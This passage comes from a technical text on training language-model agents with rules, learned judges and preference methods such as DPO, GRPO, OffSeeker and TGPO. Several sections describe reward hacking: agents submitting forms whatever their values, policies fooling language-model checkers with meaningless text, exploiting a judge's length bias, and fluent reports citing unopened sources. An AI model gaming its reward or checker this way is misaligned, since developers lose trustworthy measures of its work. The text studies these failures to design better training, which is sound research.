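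All the methods had far more unlabelled data than labels. Yang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why this can work. If N is the size of the log and K the number of labels, their bound on the policy's shortfall is, without constants and logarithms, of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{N(1-\gamma)^2}}+\sqrt{\frac{d}{K(1-\gamma)}}$$

where C measures how poorly the log covers the relevant behaviour and d how complex the possible rewards are. The first term covers what the learner doesn't know about the consequences of actions, and a large log reduces it without any labels. The second covers what it doesn't know about the goal, which a few well-chosen labels can settle if d is small. This bound assumes that the labeller can compare fresh runs of chosen policies. Restricting the comparisons to recorded trajectories adds a third term, which also shrinks as the log grows. More unlabelled trips do not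 reduce the second term, so they cannot correct a misunderstanding of the goal, such as the reward for spinning that Tien and colleagues' model learned.

The van company has several thousand unlabelled trips, and its idea of good driving is hard to write as a formula. If the log is varied enough, with some vans braking early and others late at the same junctions, a reward model could learn which to favour and apply that preference across the whole log. Cloning would give nearly the same policy as a reward model if every van ran the same software and behaved the same way at each junction.

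## Rules and learned judges in training language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser or a code runner. A program can check the results of much of the work people give these agents, whereas good driving is hard to put into a formula. For example, a program can run tests on a bug fix or compare the answer to a maths problem with a reference. Developers use learned judges where no such check exists, and sometimes where one does.

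### From driving to browsing

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt and the text so far as the state, the next token as the action and the finished text as the trajectory. For agents, it is often easier to treat a larger step as one action. Given a question, a research agent repeatedly writes some reasoning, runs a web search and reads the results until it answers. The state is the transcript so far, and the action is the next piece of reasoning with its tool call. For an agent that operates websites, the state includes the page on screen, and the actions are clicks, scrolls and typing.

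When an agent calls a tool, the result comes from outside the model. Luv Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, warns that a model trained to predict tool results learns to invent them, so the training loss should count only the tokens the model produced.

Tool results also complicate DPO, whose normalising terms cancel when two answers start from the same prompt. For plain text, the terms cancel over a whole answer because adding a given token always leads to the same next state. A search engine can return different results for the same query, and this randomness leaves an extra term in the comparison.

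Developers can choose among several rules:

| Rule | What it needs | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer matches | A reference answer | Rejects a right answer in an unfamiliar form |
| The tests pass | A set of tests | Accepts code that fails in a case nobody tested |
| The patch (a set of code changes) resembles the accepted one | A logged human fix | Marks down a different fix that works |
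| The website ends in the right state | The page and field values that the task called for | Ignores harm done along the way |
| The step passes a check | A checker for single actions | Passes a step that causes trouble later |

A careless version of the fourth rule might check only that a form was submitted. Luv Verma points out that the agent would then learn to submit a form regardless of the values in it.

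### What counts as offline

Zhao and colleagues distinguish whether training is offline or online from whether it is off-policy or on-policy. Off-policy training uses trajectories from another source, while on-policy training uses the model's own current attempts.

*SWE-RL* (2025) shows that training from a log is not necessarily offline. Its log of software projects includes reported problems and the code changes that developers accepted. During training, the model writes new patches, and a rule scores them against the accepted changes. The training is not offline because the model generates new trajectories instead of taking them from the log.

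### A research agent trained on 21,000 pairs

OffSeeker is closer to the van company's position. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, built this web-research agent from an open model with eight billion parameters, and they trained it without new searches:

1. They generated 66,000 research questions, each with a reference answer, by having a language model explore the web and link obscure facts.
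2. Stronger models attempted questions with live web access. After filtering, 33,000 of the resulting trajectories served as demonstrations for the agent to imitate.
3. The imitating agent made several attempts at each task. A language-model judge scored the attempts on such qualities as logical consistency and factual correctness.
4. For each task, they paired the two highest-scoring attempts with the two lowest-scoring ones, which gives up to four pairs. They dropped ties and kept about 21,000 pairs.
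5. They trained the agent on these pairs with DPO.

The labels therefore come from a learned judge, and no reward model stands between them and the policy. These are the success rates before and after the preference stage, in per cent:

| Benchmark | After imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 |
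| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 |

The average gain is 2.2 points. The largest gain, on GAIA's 103 text-only questions, amounts to four more correct answers, which could easily be chance on its own. However, all six scores rose, which makes chance a weaker explanation for the results as a whole. The reported training settings are also inconsistent. One pass through 21,000 pairs in batches of 512 takes about 41 updates, but Zhou and colleagues report choosing the model after 200 updates.

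OffSeeker states in its subtitle that online reinforcement learning "is not all you need", and its agent matches some larger agents that had online training. In the paper's results table, online training raised a rival 30-billion-parameter agent from 28.3 to 44.1 on the Chinese BrowseComp and from 66.0 to 74.1 on GAIA, but it barely changed a nine-billion-parameter rival's Chinese BrowseComp score, which went from 15.7 to 15.1. These agents differ in data and size, so none of the comparisons isolates the effect of training offline.

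The savings are also smaller than they look. Zhou and colleagues put OffSeeker's search costs during training at zero, compared with about $350 for 50 steps of online training. But agents searched the live web to produce the demonstrations. At the paper's price of $1 per 1,000 searches and its average of 11.2 tool calls per question, the 33,000 demonstrations would have cost about $370 if every call were a search. The advantage of the offline data is that other researchers can reuse them without paying for those searches.

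### What a rule could have replaced

Every OffSeeker question has a reference answer, so a rule could have labelled many of the pairs by preferring an attempt with the right answer to one with a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues applied a similar test when they filtered the demonstrations, but they used a language model to decide whether two answers meant the same thing. Other filters were rules, such as discarding a trajectory with a failed tool call or a badly formatted step.

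The answer rule gives no label when every attempt at a task succeeds or every attempt fails. With four independent attempts per task, 68 per cent of tasks would produce both right and wrong answers if each attempt had a 25 per cent chance of success, but only 19 per cent would if the chance were 5 per cent. A judge can still rank four failures, and it can mark down an attempt that used invented search results to reach the right answer.

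Zhou and colleagues do not report a version of OffSeeker trained on answer-matching labels, so it is unknown whether those extra distinctions helped. Testing this would need no new searches, because the same attempts could be reused with only the labels changed.

### Two actions on the same page

As with the van's trips, labeling a whole attempt as failed also counts against its good steps, such as the nine form fields an agent filled in correctly before making a mistake in the tenth.

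Luv Verma recommends comparing single actions instead, using a checking program that marks each of a web agent's actions as a pass or a fail. The engineer groups actions from different attempts that share a web address, page structure and goal, then pairs each passing action with each failing one. In one such pair, setting a priority field to "High" might be preferred over setting it to "Low". This pairing is practical because two browsers often reach exactly the same state. Two robots rarely do, so PREFINE had to generate its alternative actions.

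*TGPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a 6.5-point gain over a version of DPO that already used step-level labels. The book misreads this earlier work on web agents when it cites it as showing that whole-trajectory pairing lowers the success rate by about 6.5 per cent.

Another comparison in their paper tests the point properly. They used KTO, which needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each example, not a pair. In one version, each step took the label of its whole trajectory. In the other, they merged matching pages from different attempts into a tree and used it to label each step. The whole-trajectory labels contradicted one another on 38.7 per cent of the data for one benchmark and 27.0 per cent for the other, typically because the same click appeared in both a successful and a failed attempt.

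| Training | Online-Mind2Web | C-WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| KTO, whole-trajectory labels | 27.1% | 72.9% |
| KTO, step labels | 34.4% | 77.6% |
| DPO, step labels | 34.0% | 72.1% |
| TGPO, step labels with weights | 38.4% | 78.6% |

Step labels therefore raised success by 7.3 points on the first benchmark, or about 22 of its 300 tasks. They raised it by 4.7 points on the second, which has only 50 tasks, so the gain there is between two and three tasks.

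TGPO's step scores come mostly from written rules, even though Chen and colleagues call the scorer a "process reward model". It adds a point for a correctly formatted action, subtracts one for going round in a loop, and adds a point if a vision-language model confirms that the page changed as expected. The largest part measures progress:

$$R_{\text{subgoal}}=\frac{\text{fewest steps the task needs}}{\text{steps taken so far}+\text{fewest steps still needed}}$$

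If a task needs five steps and the agent has wasted five, this score is 5/10, or 0.5. Chen and colleagues multiply it by a number between 2 and 5 before adding it to the other terms.

TGPO then weights each pair by the difference between the two scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores at that page. This is meant to focus training on important decisions, but when a page has only two recorded actions, the standard deviation is half the difference, so the weight is always 2. The weighting can distinguish important pages from trivial ones only where the log has at least three different actions.

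### When developers avoid a learned reward

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives the best-known argument for rules. For maths, code and logic, the company rewarded its model for giving a correct final answer or passing tests, and for using the correct format. It used no neural reward model on these tasks because it had found such models "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". Retraining them would also have taken more computing power and complicated the pipeline.

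The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to a question and compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If 4 of 16 answers are right and each right answer earns 1 point, the right answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training with rule-based rewards alone.

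DeepSeek-AI did not publish a matched run on the same maths problems using a learned reward, so the result does not measure how much worse that would have performed. The company did report a related failure, in which training on a reward model for helpfulness kept raising the reward while performance on programming contests fell.

DeepSeek-AI still used reward models for general requests, where no answer key exists. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers, each judged four times by another language model with the answers in shuffled order. In the final training stage of 1,700 steps, it used these preference rewards only for the last 400, because longer use risked reward hacking.

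A rule can also measure correctness poorly. *SWE-RL* gives a patch −1 if its format is wrong and otherwise a score from 0 to 1 for its textual similarity to the accepted patch. Suppose the accepted fix changes `if speed > limit:` to `if speed >= limit:`. Applied to that line alone, the same similarity function gives the original buggy line 0.97, because only one character differs, but gives `if not speed < limit:`, which fixes the bug, 0.82.

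*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared this kind of rule with a learned judge. It trained models to repair code using either textual similarity or a language model's estimate of whether two patches meant the same thing. The learned score produced better repairs, and textual similarity was unreliable below 0.5. Neither signal requires running the code. DeepSeek-AI's argument for rules applies to checks that are close to the real goal, not to every formula a program can calculate.

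### Errors in answer checkers

Even checking an answer against a reference takes some judgement. A checker that compares characters rejects 0.5 when the reference is 1/2, so developers use programs that recognise equivalent expressions. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* that such programs rarely accepted a wrong answer but rejected about one in seven correct answers. Language-model checkers recognised more correct answers, but a policy could learn during training to fool some of them with meaningless text.

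A checker that rejects correct answers in unusual notation wastes good attempts and teaches the model to write answers in the expected form. If the checker accepts an empty answer, the model can earn reward easily, and training will make that answer more common once the model finds it. A checker with fewer errors on a fixed test can therefore be worse for online training.

### Random rewards that worked

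Rewards that ignore the answer have also raised scores. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Models from the Llama and OLMo families often gained nothing from random rewards.

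Part of their explanation is how GRPO limits each update. It typically stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by 20 per cent. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot rise that far, so the upper limit never affects it, but a rare token reaches the limit when it rises from 0.01 to 0.012. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally on average, but the limit tilts the result towards what the model already tends to write. This model tended to reason in code, which often led it to right answers.

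Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found a further cause. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 question, the Qwen model reproduced the rest 54.6 per cent of the time, which suggests that the questions were in its training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards helped and random ones did not. As with the survival instinct in offline control, useful existing behaviour made a bad reward look good, although the mechanism is different. The same precaution of also training with a random reward for comparison applies here, preferably on more than one family of models.

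### Offline, semi-online and online training

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured the effect of generating new answers during training. They started every run from the same Llama model with eight billion parameters. In offline DPO, that model generated all the answers before training began, while in online DPO the current model generated new ones at every update. Semi-online DPO replaced the generating model with the current one only every 5, 10 or 100 updates.

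For maths problems, a rule checked the answers, and each pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer. For open-ended requests, an existing reward model scored the answers, and each pair contained the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. The first three columns below show accuracy on maths tests, and the other two show the scores a version of GPT-4 gave to open-ended answers.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
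|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Offline training achieved 56 per cent of online DPO's gain on Math500 but only 24 per cent of its gain on Arena-Hard. On the maths tests, refreshing the attempts every 100 updates worked about as well as refreshing them at every update, and scored 58.9 on Math500. Most of the benefit therefore came from using reasonably recent attempts. This matters for agents because each attempt can take many minutes.

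The rule and the reward model also had different side effects. The reward model favoured long answers, and the policies exploited this by writing more, so Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when choosing which version to keep. Training only on open-ended requests lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4 to 35.0. Adding problems with a rule-based check to the training gave 57.3, and also raised the score on Arena-Hard, whose requests have no such check, from 50.4 to 57.1 under a different judge.

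### Why judging can be easier than generating

A reward model fitted to preference labels contains no information that the labels lack. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why fitting one first should help at all. Like Rafailov and colleagues, they prove that under ideal conditions, fitting a reward model and then training the policy against it gives the same result as training the policy directly on the labels.

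In their experiments, which trained small models to summarise online posts, online DPO outperformed offline DPO with the same human preferences and loss. For the online version, they fitted a reward model to the preferences, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and paired the summary the reward model ranked highest with the one it ranked lowest. GPT-4o then compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people. The smaller model won 26.2 per cent of comparisons before preference training, 49.7 per cent after offline DPO and 56.1 per cent after online DPO. A second pass of offline DPO raised its win rate to only 52.2 per cent, so extra training alone does not explain the difference.

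Swamy and colleagues argue that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they are large enough to learn complicated ones. Fitting the reward first finds a simple standard of quality, and the second stage then searches only among policies that do well by that standard, while direct training searches among all policies. Nika and colleagues' earlier bounds favour a reward model when the reward has fewer features than the policy, and Swamy and colleagues' argument extends the idea to networks of equal size.

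Several results fit the explanation. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters chose among a larger model's summaries about as well as one with 6.9 billion, which suggests that judging is simple. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also tests two cases in which online training's advantage should disappear. In the first, summaries are two words long, so writing is hardly harder than judging, and online training led offline training by 23.2 to 21.9 per cent. The second scores summaries by their word overlap with a reference summary that the model never saw. Judging then requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training scored 0.352 and offline training 0.354.

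The evidence comes from summarisation, and the larger advantage for agents on long tasks is only the paper's prediction. An agent's reward may be harder to learn than a summary's, because a fluent research report can cite sources that the agent never opened. Where a program can check the outcome exactly, it already serves as the simple judge, so the developer does not need to train one.

### Rubrics

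A rubric is a written list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. For a research agent, the criteria might be that the report answers the question, each figure has a source, and the agent opened the pages it quotes. People write the criteria, as they do rules, but a learned judge determines whether each one is met. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models this way on medical and scientific questions, and their best version outperformed training on a judge's single overall score.

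*Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (Lin, Li et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to an agent that operates a phone. Some users want the agent to refuse permissions and log out afterwards, while others want it to finish the task as quickly as possible. A written scheme scores categories of action, such as denying a permission, and a language model helps recognise actions that mean the same thing. The training method, TIPO, gives more weight to steps where the preferred and rejected actions have very different scores.

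Because the careful trajectory often has more steps, Lin and colleagues fill the gaps in the shorter one with "no action". Their method ignores any position where the preferred trajectory has one of these gaps. This removes noise, but also discards cases in which the user would prefer the agent to do nothing. Compliance with the user's privacy preference was 31.9 with a step-by-step version of DPO, 38.9 with the weights and 46.2 with both changes. A measure of whether the agent treated the two kinds of user differently rose from 59.3 to 63.0 and then 66.7 per cent. Those figures match 16, 17 and 18 cases out of 27, so each increase may represent a single case.

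A rubric lets people inspect and correct the standard, but it has weaknesses of both rules and learned judges. Its writers can omit a criterion, and the judge can misapply one. Adding the criteria into a total also reintroduces trade-offs between them, so an agent might make up for a wrong answer with excellent formatting. To prevent this, Luv Verma recommends counting the other points only if the outcome is correct.

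### Practice in late 2026

By late 2026, developers commonly combine these methods in stages. Luv Verma's plan for a web agent starts with imitation of a stronger model, continues with DPO on pairs of single actions, and ends with the agent practising in a sandboxed browser while a program checks the outcome. The stronger model's trajectories can be used in the first two stages but do not suit the last, because its updates assume that the agent itself produced the attempts. Zhao and colleagues conclude that progress increasingly depends on how developers combine stages, more than on any one training objective.

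Recent research focuses on better comparisons between single steps. Earlier methods had to find two attempts that happened to reach the same page. *TSBPO* (October 2026) returns the environment to a chosen earlier point and lets the agent continue in several ways, so that the final outcomes show which choice was better. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (November 2026) also branches from shared states and uses actions from successful attempts to guide some of the branches. Both need an environment that can return to an earlier state, such as a test website, so they cannot be used with only a log of past trips.

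*Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) questions the use of pairwise labels. Training on a strict preference between two actions keeps pushing their probabilities apart, as DPO does with any noiseless rule, and ignores whatever value the actions share. Even if both usually lead to success, the label still marks one as worse. The proposed method uses the outcomes to set a target probability for each action and stops when the policy reaches it, so it can raise the probabilities of both.
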